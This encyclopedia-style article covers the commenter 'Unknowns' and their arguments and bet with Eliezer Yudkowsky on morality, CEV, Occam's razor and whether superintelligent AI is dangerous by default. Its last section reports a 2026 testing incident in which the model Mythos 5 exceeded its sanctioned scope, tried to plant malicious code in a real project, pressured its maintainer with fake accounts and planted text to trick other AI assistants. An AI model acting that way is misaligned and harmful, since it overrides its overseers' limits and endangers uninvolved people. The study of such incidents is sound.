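# "Unknowns": the pseudonymous commenter who argued and bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI

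## Who "Unknowns" is online, and what Yudkowsky was arguing in 2008

"Unknowns" is the pseudonym of a commenter who argued with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on two websites between about 2007 and 2015. The commenter disputed Yudkowsky's account of morality. They also doubted that a superintelligent AI, one clearly more intelligent than any human, would destroy the world unless its designers had taken special care over its goals. The two bet on this in December 2008, $10 against $1,000, and the bet is still open.

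The first of the two websites was Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily from 2007 to 2009. Within a short stretch, the LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles* lists posts on a paradox about gambles, discount rates, altruism and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A commenter in December 2008 put the blog's traffic at over a quarter of a million page views a month. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a writer on decision theory and ethics who popularized the idea of friendly artificial intelligence. He founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in 2008 was called the Singularity Institute.

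In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion forum where any member can post, and his Overcoming Bias essays moved there along with their comments. In a guide for new users, the lead moderator describes the site's culture as "uncommon for web forums". In practice, members have argued at length in comment threads, often about probability, and made a habit of betting on their disagreements.

### The accounts

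The commenter used the name "Unknown" on Overcoming Bias. When LessWrong imported the blog's archive, it created accounts for the old commenters, and this commenter's remarks ended up under three accounts, all with versions of the name "Unknown". One, Unknown2, has no posts but has comments from around the end of 2008, including several about the bet.

The Unknowns account is separate and was opened on LessWrong itself. Two of its four posts, "A Proof of Occam's Razor" and "Justifying Induction", date from about 2010. The other two, "Why I will Win my Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky" and "Is Belief in Belief a Useful Concept?", date from about 2014. Its comments continue until about 2015.

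The third post's title is the clearest link between the old name and the new one. Unknowns also wrote about "my bet with Eliezer" in a LessWrong thread of predictions for the coming decade. In a later exchange about the wager's terms, they recalled being asked in the original thread how much time the test would need, and answering a week. That answer is in Unknown2's archive, addressed to a commenter called Ben Jones. The LessWrong wiki's *bets registry*, a list of bets between members, records the person who paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 as "Unknown".

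All of this rests on the commenter's own word, and someone else could in principle have taken up the name. But an impostor would have had little to gain. In a comment that LessWrong keeps under *All of Unknown2's Comments + Replies*, the commenter told Yudkowsky that the envelope with the $10 also contained a means of identification, so that nobody else could claim the winnings.

The same arrangement protected their anonymity. Unknowns explained to Jones that the identification would show only that the claimant had sent the money, "not who it is who sent it". In another comment they declined to give some details because these might have revealed their identity. Unknowns therefore used a pseudonym deliberately, and a reader needs only the public comments to follow the arguments.

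Another LessWrong account, entirelyuseless2, has commented on some of the same subjects. Its owner does not claim on the profile to be Unknowns, and it has not been established that they are the same person.

### "A Proof of Occam's Razor"

Unknowns also wrote about belief and decision theory. *Is Belief in Belief a Useful Concept?* divides beliefs into "binary" ones, which people state as simply true or false and can choose at will, and "quasi-Bayesian" ones. In 2015 Unknowns was arguing about a version of Newcomb's problem. In the original puzzle, a predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one. In the other version, a gene determines what the box contains. Unknowns held, contrary to some people, that the two cases are identical, because in both the choice only reveals what is already there.

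Unknowns's most discussed post was *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, with 139 comments. It was published by 22 August 2010, when "Justifying Induction" linked to it. Occam's razor is the rule to prefer the simpler explanation, other things being equal. Yudkowsky had asked how to measure simplicity in *Occam's Razor*. He rejected the length of an English sentence as a measure, using an example from the novelist Robert Heinlein. "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" is short but explains nothing.

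Unknowns tried to show that some form of the razor must hold whatever the measure. The argument goes like this:

1. Write each hypothesis with a finite number of words, in a language that has a finite vocabulary. English will do, and so will a programming language.
2. Give each hypothesis a whole number for its complexity. The simplest hypotheses get 1, there is no highest number, and only finitely many hypotheses share any one number.
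3. Take all the mutually exclusive hypotheses that could explain some set of data, and give each a prior probability, meaning the probability it has before the evidence comes in. These probabilities add up to 1.
4. Work out the average probability at each level of complexity, and call the averages x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. If level k has nₖ hypotheses, then n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + n₃x₃ + … = 1. Each level has at least one hypothesis, so the plain sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … cannot be more than 1.
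5. Infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero. So only finitely many levels can have an average as high as x₁. Beyond some level, every average is lower than x₁, and the same goes for x₂ and each of the others.

In a stronger version of the claim, every hypothesis beyond some level of complexity is less probable than every hypothesis of complexity 1. Unknowns left the short derivation to the reader. If the least probable hypothesis of complexity 1 has a probability of 0.001, at most 1,000 hypotheses can be at least that probable, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Any hypothesis more complex than all of those must have a probability below 0.001.

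Five years later Unknowns summarized the idea in one line: simpler hypotheses are on average more probable "as long as there is a minimum complexity and no maximum complexity". Any hypothesis has finitely many simpler ones and infinitely many more complex ones, and probability cannot stay high across infinitely many hypotheses. One commenter pointed out an unstated assumption that probabilities still add up in the usual way when there are infinitely many of them. Without it, every hypothesis could have probability zero while the whole set had probability 1.

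The main objection came from a member called cousin_it, who noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what complexity is. If complexity is replaced with an invented property called "flubbity", with finitely many hypotheses at each degree of flubbity, the same steps prove that less flubby hypotheses are on average more probable. Cousin_it then defined flubbity as 1,000,000 minus complexity for hypotheses with a complexity below 1,000,000, and as equal to complexity for the rest. The proof still works, but all the hypotheses anyone is likely to compare may well have a complexity below 1,000,000, and among those the "flubby razor" favors the more complex ones.

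Unknowns agreed that the statement was weak and said this was deliberate, because they wanted it to hold in all possible worlds and for every logically consistent choice of priors. Someone could consistently put 99% of their belief on one hypothesis of complexity 1,000,000 and spread the remaining 1% over the rest, so a proof that covers all consistent priors can't show that every simpler hypothesis is more probable than every more complex one. They thought people learn from experience which measure of complexity to use. Mathematical simplicity works well for the path of a ball through the air. For a human-shaped footprint in the mud, "a human did it" is the simple explanation, even though a mathematical description of a human would be enormously long.

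Another member, JamesAndrix, answered that this moves the difficulty from choosing between theories to choosing how to encode them. cousin_it asked why anyone should want a theorem that covers every consistent prior, when the point of the razor is to show why some priors work better than others. Unknowns replied that if the razor worked only in some worlds, its success would be a matter of luck, with no ultimate reason behind it.

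Unknowns was right about the mathematics, and cousin_it withdrew an early remark that the proof could not be correct. But cousin_it had the stronger argument about the proof's usefulness, because a result about what happens as complexity goes to infinity does not help a scientist choose between two actual theories. Unknowns edited the post to make the proof's limited meaning clearer, and readers' votes left the post with a net score of zero.

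### Yudkowsky's position

Yudkowsky's 2008 case about AI begins with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which was later named the orthogonality thesis. In a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted on his blog, Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". He concluded that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who recognizes what is right thereby has some motive to do it. Caplan (2016) replied that he agreed AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure of.

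The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to kill people even without hating them, because their bodies consist of atoms it could turn into paperclips. The example was already common on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and Unknowns used it in comments there.

Yudkowsky thought people would probably not have time to notice and correct an AI with a bad goal, because the AI would improve itself from below human ability to far above it in days or weeks. He called this "foom". In December 2008, partway through a long debate with Hanson on this question, he set out his views without the supporting arguments in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that once an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably, each gain helps produce the next until the system nears the limits of its hardware.

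Yudkowsky expected a fast rise because he thought human timescales covered only a narrow range of processor steps. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason why the rise should happen to fall within that range. He added that his core argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than a week. One commenter objected that two years could give the world time to find the AI and destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for that long is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

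He expected an unfriendly AI by default. Researchers with shallow insight would build a system that improved itself haphazardly, and its goals might drift as it did so. Eventually it would become clever enough to improve itself without further drift, and whatever goals it had by then would be permanent.

He called the alternative Friendly AI, meaning an AI deliberately designed so that its goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that the designers would need a guarantee that holds through a billion successive self-modifications. The guarantee would cover how the AI searches for actions, since nobody can guarantee what those actions will lead to in the outside world. Neither testing nor good intentions would be enough, and an English instruction such as "make people happy" could not express the goals.

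For the AI's goals, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The programmers would have the AI work out where people's values would settle after full reflection, then adopt whatever had the most coherent support across the whole species, rather than give it a list of things they approved of. Yudkowsky, who called himself strongly individualistic, hoped a good superintelligence would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background, but under his own proposal he could not program that hope in.

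Hanson was not persuaded that this removed the programmer's values. He wrote in the comments that wanting whatever a certain process chooses is still wanting something, and that many people would see building an AI to impose that choice as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky compared the plan to splitting a pie into three shares. He said that the person who volunteers to do that does value fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie.

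## Whose morality would a Friendly AI follow?

Hanson objected that anyone who built CEV into an AI would still be imposing something on everyone else. Unknowns made a similar complaint, starting from Yudkowsky's own account of what "right" means, which Yudkowsky explained in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008.

### Yudkowsky's account of "right"

The main post in the series is Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), which begins with a child tied to a railroad track. If it is right to save the child, then it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, and to pull the string that flips the switch. A planner passes the label "right" back from a good outcome to the actions that lead to it. The label has to start somewhere, and Yudkowsky thought it started with a huge collection of concerns, which nobody can write down in full. The collection includes whether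 everyone survives, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives, as well as the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them.

Yudkowsky called this collection a computation. He held that its answers can be true or false, even though physical objects have no moral tags attached. He compared it to a mind that automatically sees any group of objects as the remainder when their number is divided by 5, so 17 objects and 2 objects look alike. The remainder isn't an extra ingredient in the objects, but anyone who thinks that 17 leaves a remainder of 3 is mistaken.

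He also held that the standard stays fixed when a person's wishes change. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might do it, but it would still be wrong. He uses "right" to mean the standard he has now, not whatever he might want later.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky made the same point with two calculators. One computes 2 + 3, so only 5 is correct. The other computes what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct. He thought human morality was like the first calculator, and that an AI told to "do what I want" would be like the second. If the programmer weakly wanted something hard to get, the AI could change the programmer to strongly want iron atoms, and then make lots of them.

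In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked about an imaginary woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's standard includes how she would respond to those arguments, and that "should" normally refers to the values they would lead her to. But he admitted that people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. He saw no guarantee that moral argument leads to a single system of values, let alone one that everybody shares.

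### The objection from differing standards

Arguments from moral disagreement are very old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, since one person thinks a thing good and another thinks it bad. Unknowns was worried about something narrower, the differences that would remain after everyone had thought everything through. They first raised this as a guess about where Yudkowsky's posts were heading, and later repeated it more forcefully. Together the two comments make this argument:

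1. What is right for a person depends on that person's own extrapolated desires or, in the later version, on the "complicated calculation" in that person's brain.
2. These calculations are so complicated that no two people can have exactly the same one.
3. Anyone who programs an AI is therefore morally obliged to make it carry out their own morality.
4. By everyone else's standards, that morality is immoral.
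5. Everyone else is therefore morally obliged to stop them.

Unknowns concluded that all of them were "morally obliged to prevent Eliezer from programming an AI", and added that Yudkowsky's morality would be immoral even if all of them thought otherwise. This follows from Yudkowsky's own example of the pill, because if a person's standard is fixed, changing their opinion can't make a rival standard right.

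Yudkowsky accepted something close to premise 1, as long as it refers to calculations, not desires. In his exchange with Ord, he was willing to speak of each person having their own moral question.

Yudkowsky used evolution to argue against premise 2 in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A gene that works only together with another gene has little advantage until the other one is common. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and 10% of the population carries each of them. Only one person in a million will have all six, so natural selection can do almost nothing to favor the adaptation. Complex machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone has the parts, so Yudkowsky concluded that people everywhere have nearly the same brain design and the same basic emotions. A month later, in *The Meaning of Right*, he called this psychological unity the obvious reason to hope that human moralities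 overlap.

This is a good argument that humans share a common design, but people with the same design can still care about things to different degrees. The commenter Z. M. Davis pointed out that what all humans have in common can't settle a moral dispute between two of them. Another commenter, Virge, gave sexual orientation as an example of a real difference between human brains that more information would not remove. Virge also thought Yudkowsky was protecting his theory by treating people who didn't fit it, such as psychopaths, as defective.

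Yudkowsky replied to Virge in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). He wrote "I don't claim to be sure at all", and later in the thread he denied having said that all humans would end up with the same moral standard. He claimed that people underestimate how much they have in common, and that many of their disputes might disappear if both sides knew all the facts. In a later LessWrong discussion, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a commenter gave the example of a Catholic and someone who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, who now want very different futures. The commenter thought Catholicism was false and would not survive full reflection, so the two people's extrapolated wishes need not conflict.

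Unknowns offered themselves as a counterexample. A commenter called Mike did not eat steak, because cows might feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans of cattle could bring him and steak eaters to agree. Unknowns answered that they accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Yudkowsky asked whether they would eat Yoda, the wise alien from *Star Wars*. They replied that they would eat sentient creatures but not intelligent ones.

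Taken literally, premise 2 is almost certainly true, since it requires only that any two people differ slightly. Yudkowsky did not need to deny it. In his post, two imaginary people, Bob and Sally, argue about abortion. Bob is happy to treat their standards as shared if they match "up to the third decimal place", or closely enough to give the same answer.

Premise 4 is weaker, because people can have different values without finding each other immoral. Yudkowsky distinguished the values he would enforce on other people from those he wouldn't, such as sexual orientation or a taste for pepperoni pizza. A commenter in *Seq Rerun: Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a later thread about the same post, made Bob a family man and Sally an athlete. They may well agree that Bob should go to his sister's concert tonight and that Sally should train. Different standards of justice would put them in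 real conflict, but the commenter thought nobody had shown that theirs differed.

Yudkowsky's best reply was to premise 3. He wrote in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that if most people would reject one of his values even when fully informed, he could still argue for it, but it would be wrong for him to build an AI that enforced it on them. He said CEV was meant to reflect this. So his morality forbids him to build such an AI, although premise 3 says it requires him to.

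A commenter called Roko disagreed with this restraint and would have extrapolated only the wishes of perhaps a thousand to a million people whose outlook was similar to Roko's. Yudkowsky answered that the plan should be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes of Syracuse had carried it out. Archimedes would no doubt have thought the differences between Syracuse and Rome were enormously important, but hardly anyone today can say what they were.

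Sebastian Hagen, another commenter, saw building a superintelligent AI as simply a very effective way of fighting for one's values. Someone else later asked why Yudkowsky didn't have the AI extrapolate him alone, since if he really cares about what humanity wants, the AI would discover that and act on it. But this gives the same result as extrapolating everyone only if his concern for other people is as strong as he believes and would survive extrapolation. If the AI extrapolates everyone from the start, other people don't have to rely on that.

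Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. An AI might be slightly wrong by a person's standards but still much better than the one that would be built instead, and then that person has no duty to stop it. Unknowns themselves thought Yudkowsky's AI was extremely unlikely to be the first, because so many other people were trying to build one.

After other commenters brought up compromise, Unknowns changed their mind about the objection. They still thought people's moralities were "bound to be different in the complex portions". But each morality has simpler parts that favor compromise, and with these included, everyone's morality might turn out the same. Suppose one person slightly prefers future A and another slightly prefers future B, but both care more about reaching a future everyone can accept. Both may then rank a third future, C, first, even though they still disagree about A and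 B.

This is a better answer to the objection than psychological unity, because it works even if people's values differ. But it requires everyone to care enough about compromise, and Unknowns said only that this outcome was possible. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky considered a version of his pie example in which one of the three people is a psychopath who insists on having the whole pie. He wrote that politics might settle the matter without violence, but that this would not be agreement about values.

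### "Horrified at the results of CEV"

Yudkowsky had proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and he told the commenters in 2008 that he had designed it partly for the case where people don't all want the same thing. In a comment from the Unknown2 account, Unknowns guessed that he would be "horrified at the results of CEV", although most people would be happy with them. They considered this obvious because they thought his personal morality was so far from that of the human race.

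One of their reasons was his attitude to gradual change. Yudkowsky had warned that people who upgraded their own brains might not notice if their goals shifted a little at a time. Unknowns replied that this already happens to everyone without upgrades, and that people tend to be pleased because they judge the change by their new goals and see it as an improvement.

That is probably a fair description of how most people feel about growing older. But someone who had taken the murder pill would also be pleased with their new goals, so being pleased afterwards can't show that a change was good. Yudkowsky judged a change by its source. He counted it as progress if it came from the person's existing standard, such as through an argument they would accept, and as harm if it came from an unwelcome force, such as an unfriendly AI reprogramming their brain. If most people are more relaxed than this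 about how their goals change, an AI that followed humanity's wishes might allow changes that Yudkowsky would hate.

The other reason came from Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", in which humans meet the Babyeaters, aliens who eat their own children and believe this is right. Unknowns wrote that they would greatly prefer a universe with Babyeaters in it to one run by a paperclip maximizer, and would even rather be a Babyeater. They took this as strong evidence that human morality was less unified than Yudkowsky believed, and the only other explanation they could think of was that they weren't human. They also repeated their prediction about CEV.

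This is weak evidence because it is one person's preference, and it suggests a division within the species only if many other people would choose the paperclips. It is also a first reaction, and CEV depends on what people would want after much more thought.

Yudkowsky might not have been very troubled by the prediction. In his exchange with Ord, he remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization, and he counted such changes as progress. He did take seriously a related worry from another commenter, Michael Vassar, who had been trying to convince him that most of humanity might be "selfish bastards". Yudkowsky wrote that he might post his thoughts on the problem later.

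### Torture and dust specks

Unknowns did agree with Yudkowsky on at least one ethical question. Yudkowsky had asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a dust speck in the eye. He chose the torture as the lesser evil, and Unknowns defended that choice at length and even volunteered to be the person tortured.

The number 3^^^3 is far too large to write out. The smaller number 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or 3²⁷, which equals 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s.

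Unknowns asked readers to imagine a lever with 7,625,597,484,987 settings. Each setting reduces the torture by the same amount, equivalent to about 0.0002 seconds of it. It also increases the number of people from n to 3^n and gives everyone the pain of one dust speck.

| Setting | Number of people | What each person suffers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 years of torture and a speck |
| 2 | 3 | About 0.0002 seconds less torture, and a speck |
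| 3 | 27 | About 0.0004 seconds less torture, and a speck |
| 4 | 7,625,597,484,987 | About 0.0006 seconds less torture, and a speck |
| 5 | 3 to the power of 7,625,597,484,987 | About 0.0008 seconds less torture, and a speck |

By the last setting, only about 0.0002 seconds of torture are left. One more step of the same kind removes that too and leaves 3^^^3 people with a dust speck each.

Each step seems to make things worse, since vastly more people suffer almost exactly as much. If every step does make things worse, the specks at the end of the series must be worse than the torture at the beginning. Someone who prefers the specks must therefore either find a step that does not make things worse or reject the rule that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Preferences that break this rule can be circular.

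A commenter called Doug tried to supply such a step with a formula. Under his formula, pain below an intensity of 0.393 could never add up to 50 years of torture, however many people felt it, but enough pain at 0.394 could. Unknowns pointed out that these two pains differ by 0.001, which Doug had set as the pain of a dust speck. The formula therefore implies that some number of people suffering at 0.394 is worse than any number suffering at 0.393. Unknowns asked whether Doug believed this or only wanted to show that it was logically possible.

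A better answer, which avoids the sharp line, defines the badness of a situation as the pain each person feels multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of people. One person's torture counts at half its full strength. Extra victims bring the total closer to the full pain of one torture, but never beyond it. Any number of dust specks counts for less than a single speck at full strength, so the specks are better than the torture. On the lever, the first few steps make things worse. From setting 5 onward, every step is a very slight improvement, because extra people add almost nothing while each person's pain keeps falling.

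This is consistent, but it seems harder to accept than choosing the torture in the first place. At setting 5, an unimaginable number of people are tortured for almost 50 years. Under the formula, it is better to move to setting 6, where the number is incomparably larger, because each person is tortured for about 0.0002 seconds less. Unknowns had made a similar point to a commenter called Jeffrey, who argued that pain can't be added up across people because only individuals have experiences. They asked whether serial killing was then no worse than a single murder. They also argued that anyone who preferred the specks should want lower speed limits everywhere, and eventually a ban on cars, since driving gives many people a small convenience and kills a few.

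In another discussion, though, Unknowns suspected that ordinary human values do have a ceiling. Past some point, they wrote, more cheesecakes would not make things any better. A similar ceiling on harms would support people who prefer the specks, provided the ceiling for specks is lower than the badness of one torture. But Unknowns was talking about good things, and the remark doesn't imply that harms to separate people have a ceiling too.

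If small harms do add up without limit, small moral differences might too. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* made this argument against Yudkowsky. A moral difference worth only 0.0000001% of a human life, multiplied by a billion lives, is worth one whole life. A superintelligent AI would affect far more people than that, so even a mismatch well beyond Bob's third decimal place could matter a great deal. This strengthens the objection from differing standards, but the same multiplication applies to any good the AI does. An AI that achieved 99.9% of the possible future good would lose an enormous amount but still be far better than a paperclip maximizer.

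## Can an AI be proved safe, and would it be dangerous by default?

Even if everyone agreed on what a superintelligent AI should want, its designers would still have to make sure it wanted those things. Yudkowsky thought they would need a mathematical guarantee, which Unknowns argued no human could ever have. Unknowns also made a claim that did not depend on this one, that any AI able to talk with people would end up with roughly human values, so the lack of a guarantee did not worry them much.

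### The argument that no proof is possible

Yudkowsky's post "Nonsentient Optimizers", from December 2008, is about whether a powerful AI could work without being conscious. In comments now in the Unknown2 archive, Unknowns told him that he would never get the guarantee he was looking for. They argued as follows:

1. An agent that is still choosing between X and Y sees both as open to it, so it does not know which one it will choose.
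2. If someone shows it a proof that it will not do X, it will reject the proof. It will answer that it could do X if it wanted to, and that it has not decided yet.
3. A superintelligent AI understands more than any human does.
4. If even the AI cannot understand such a proof about itself, no human can.

X might be turning the universe into paperclips. Unknowns conceded that the AI could accept a proof that it was deterministic, meaning that its program and circumstances fix everything it does. The AI would then know that only one of the two actions was really possible, but not which one.

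To show that a deterministic system can still be unpredictable, Unknowns described a very short program that finds out which of two actions, X or Y, someone has predicted it will take, and then does the other. Unknowns added that people can do the same, since anyone who hears a full prediction of what they will do tomorrow can do something else.

The example is correct, but it is too weak to support the argument. Let f(p) be what the program does when given the prediction p. Then f(X) = Y and f(Y) = X. A prediction given to the program can come true only if f(p) = p, and no such p exists. But an onlooker who sees the program receive the prediction X can be certain that it will do Y. Anyone can also prove that the program will never do a third thing, Z, because nothing in it leads to Z. That proof still holds if the program receives it. A safety guarantee is the same kind of claim, since it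 rules out certain actions and leaves the rest of the AI's behavior open.

The example also weakens step 4. Unknowns thought that knowing what an agent will choose takes more "power of understanding" than the agent has. They accepted that a superintelligent AI might well know what a human was about to do, even if the human did not, but denied that a less intelligent outsider could know this about an agent. Yet a child could understand the contrary program completely. Nobody can tell the program a true prediction of its choice, however simple or complex it is, because its choice depends on the prediction it is given.

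Step 1 has a gap too, which Unknowns themselves pointed out. They said they could kill themselves or go on living, but knew they would go on living because they had already decided to. So an agent can know it won't do something if the question is already settled for it. The designers of a Friendly AI would want the question of killing everyone to be settled from the start, so that the AI wouldn't do it. Unknowns told the commenter James Andrix that the AI would still believe it would do X if later events gave it a reason to. But whether any event could give it a reason depends on its goals, and the proof would be about those goals.

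Andrix and Unknowns also discussed a program with a line of code making it reply "hahaha" when someone types "tickle". Such a program could read its own code and know what it would do. Unknowns said that the reply was no more a decision than shivering in the cold, and that an AI able to modify itself might remove the line. The second point is better, because a proof about an AI's current code is of little use if the AI can rewrite that code, unless the proof also covers the rewriting.

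In a reply to a commenter called Emile, Unknowns accepted that someone might prove that an ordinary chess program makes only legal moves. They thought no one could prove this about an intelligent AI that plays chess, because it could try to cheat when nobody was looking, as a person could. They concluded that if anyone proved that an AI would not turn the universe into paperclips, the proof would show that the AI was "not even intelligent".

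This comes close to making the claim true by definition. An engineer could put a simple filter between an intelligent player and the board, and prove that only legal moves get through, without understanding the player. But the point about cheating is a good one. A proof covers only the actions that someone thought to describe, and the filter doesn't stop the player from talking its opponent into resigning or breaking into the computer that keeps the score.

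In an earlier comment, Unknowns had warned Yudkowsky that he might run into the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But this doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program will stop if all it does is print one word, and designers can choose to write programs whose behavior they can prove things about. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked it. People can therefore rely on a proof that is too long for anyone to hold in mind, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked.

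For AI, the hard part is stating what to prove. The seL4 team could specify exactly what a kernel should do, but nobody has specified "does not harm people" as exactly. The large AI models of the 2020s are also harder to analyze than a kernel, because training sets billions of numbers inside them and no programmer writes their goals. Unknowns may therefore be right that no human will prove a superintelligent AI safe, but their argument from free will does not establish it.

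Unknowns seems to have moved some way from that view later. In the 2015 discussion of Newcomb's problem, they wrote that a forecast of what a person will do often cannot work if the person hears it first, which is the narrower claim that the contrary program supports. They also compared the predictor in the puzzle to someone who looks at an AI's source code and sees which choice it will make. The case was imaginary, and the AI in it need not be superintelligent, but Unknowns was still treating an AI's decision as something an outsider can read from its code.

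### Showing that a catastrophe is unlikely

Unknowns did not think the lack of a proof mattered much. They told Yudkowsky that it "may be easy enough to show that it is unlikely" that an AI would turn the universe into paperclips, just as it was unlikely that they would kill themselves.

Yudkowsky wanted more than this because he expected the AI to rewrite itself about a billion times. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of spoiling the AI's goals, independently of the others, the chance that the goals survived all the changes would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per change would have to fall to about one in a hundred billion, which is too small for any amount of ordinary testing to detect. The real risks might not be independent, since an AI that had kept its goals through a million changes would probably have a sound method for keeping them. But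 someone would have to know that the method was sound, which would again require something like a proof.

For current AI models, at least one government body has settled for arguments about safety in particular settings. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, began work on "safety cases" in 2024. Its *Updates on AISI's work* defines a safety case as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. In February 2025 the institute published papers on how developers could use safety cases to put their safety plans into practice.

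One kind of safety case argues that a model cannot do a particular kind of harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. This is much easier to support than a claim about the model's goals, but it stops working when models improve. By the spring of 2026, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. A safety case for such a model has to depend on what the model is disposed to do, or on what its surroundings allow.

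### Human morality "without even trying"

Unknowns's second claim was a response to a parable that Yudkowsky published in August 2008 about the Pebblesorters, a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters don't know this and argue about the larger heaps one by one. Some are sure that any sufficiently intelligent AI would build correct heaps of its own accord. A human reader can see that it would have no reason to, and Yudkowsky wanted readers to notice that people make the same mistake about human morality.

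Unknowns thought the parable supported their view. They argued that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers, even if the Pebblesorters had never realized this themselves. If programmed to make "correct" heaps, the AI would not make heaps of 8, 9 or 1,957 pebbles (1,957 is 19 × 103). Unknowns wrote that, similarly, people who program an AI that can really communicate with human beings will give it a similar morality "without even trying".

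The weak point is the condition that the Pebblesorters have programmed the AI to make correct heaps. An intelligent AI could work out the rule by watching them. It would follow the rule only if it already had the goal of doing whatever they meant by "correct", and giving it that goal is the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. An AI with some other goal could use the rule to predict the Pebblesorters or trick them.

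The standard reply to Unknowns on LessWrong is that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. A superintelligent AI would know what its programmers had meant, perhaps better than they did, but it would act on the goals it had. The programmers also couldn't leave the problem to the AI by telling it to become good once it was clever enough to know what "good" means. They would have to give that instruction to an early version that did not yet understand it, so they would have to specify goodness by signs they believed indicated it. If they chose the signs badly, the finished AI would know this but have no reason to correct the mistake.

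The AI in this reply understands the request but pursues something else. Critics of the reply have assumed that the AI is confused. They have said that an AI that takes "make people happy" to mean "put everyone on a drug drip" would misunderstand many other things too, and would never become powerful.

A weaker form of the claim is easier to defend. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis in principle but doubt that an AI would have a goal like making paperclips in practice, because that goal is complicated and would be hard to build into an AI that learned most of its concepts from experience. Such an AI might begin with only a few simple drives, but it still might not be safe. If it wanted only to gain knowledge, or to keep as many options open as possible, it would also have reasons to take resources that people need.

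Unknowns's profile also lists "Why I will Win my Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky", the post from about 2014, with 26 comments and a net score of −3.

Unknowns was right that an AI able to converse would pick up human moral concepts without anyone writing them into it. Developers now train a language model first to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and only afterwards to behave in particular ways. By that second stage, the model already has a good grasp of what people mean by words such as "harm" and "fair", so developers don't have to define them. People still disagree about whether an AI will act on these concepts.

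### A model that attacked a real software project

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on this. UK AISI was testing whether Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team found out on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

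In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted the code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. So it might have been mistaken about the facts, and a mistaken model may still have decent values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation in simulations. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during long tasks, as it stood just before the model submitted the malicious code, and added statements suggesting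 that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with as many as 16 statements. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

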